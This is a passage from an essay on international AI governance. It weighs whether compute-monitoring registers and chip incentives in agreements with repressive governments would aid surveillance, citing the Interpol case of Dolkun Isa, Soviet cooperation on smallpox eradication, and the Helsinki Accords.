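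Monitoring tools could do more direct harm. A register of everyone who rents large amounts of computing power would help inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it would also help police find the operator of a banned website. Members of Interpol, the international police organisation, use its alerts to find fugitives abroad, but China used one to pursue Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany. Italian police detained him in Rome in 2017, and Interpol deleted the alert the next year. Democracies can misuse such tools too. In January 2026 Amodei urged them to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

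Supporters of inclusion reply that a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system would cross borders no matter who governed the country it came from. Their best example is the campaign against smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor led the final phase, and the disease was gone by 1980. According to Ken Alibek, the Soviet weapons programme was meanwhile producing smallpox by the tonne. Refusing to work with the Soviet government would not have closed its weapons plants, and smallpox would have kept killing people in other countries.

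Agreements can also help a government's critics. In the 1975 Helsinki Accords, Western states accepted Europe's post-war borders, which many exiles called a betrayal of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc promised in return to respect human rights. The Soviet bloc broke that promise, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague cited it for years, and the accords gave them an audience abroad. The accords did not protect them from the police, and several went to prison for monitoring compliance.

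The strength of the objection depends on what an agreement gives a repressive government. A limit on training takes something away from it, and a channel for reporting accidents gives it very little. Advanced chips could help it more, because they can run a surveillance system as well as a hospital's software. Negotiators could reduce the harm from monitoring by having inspectors count chips and check the size of training runs without learning the users' names. Chips given as a reward have no comparable safeguard unless they stay in data centres where outsiders can check how they are used. Few governments would agree to that, because it would let foreigners see what their police do.
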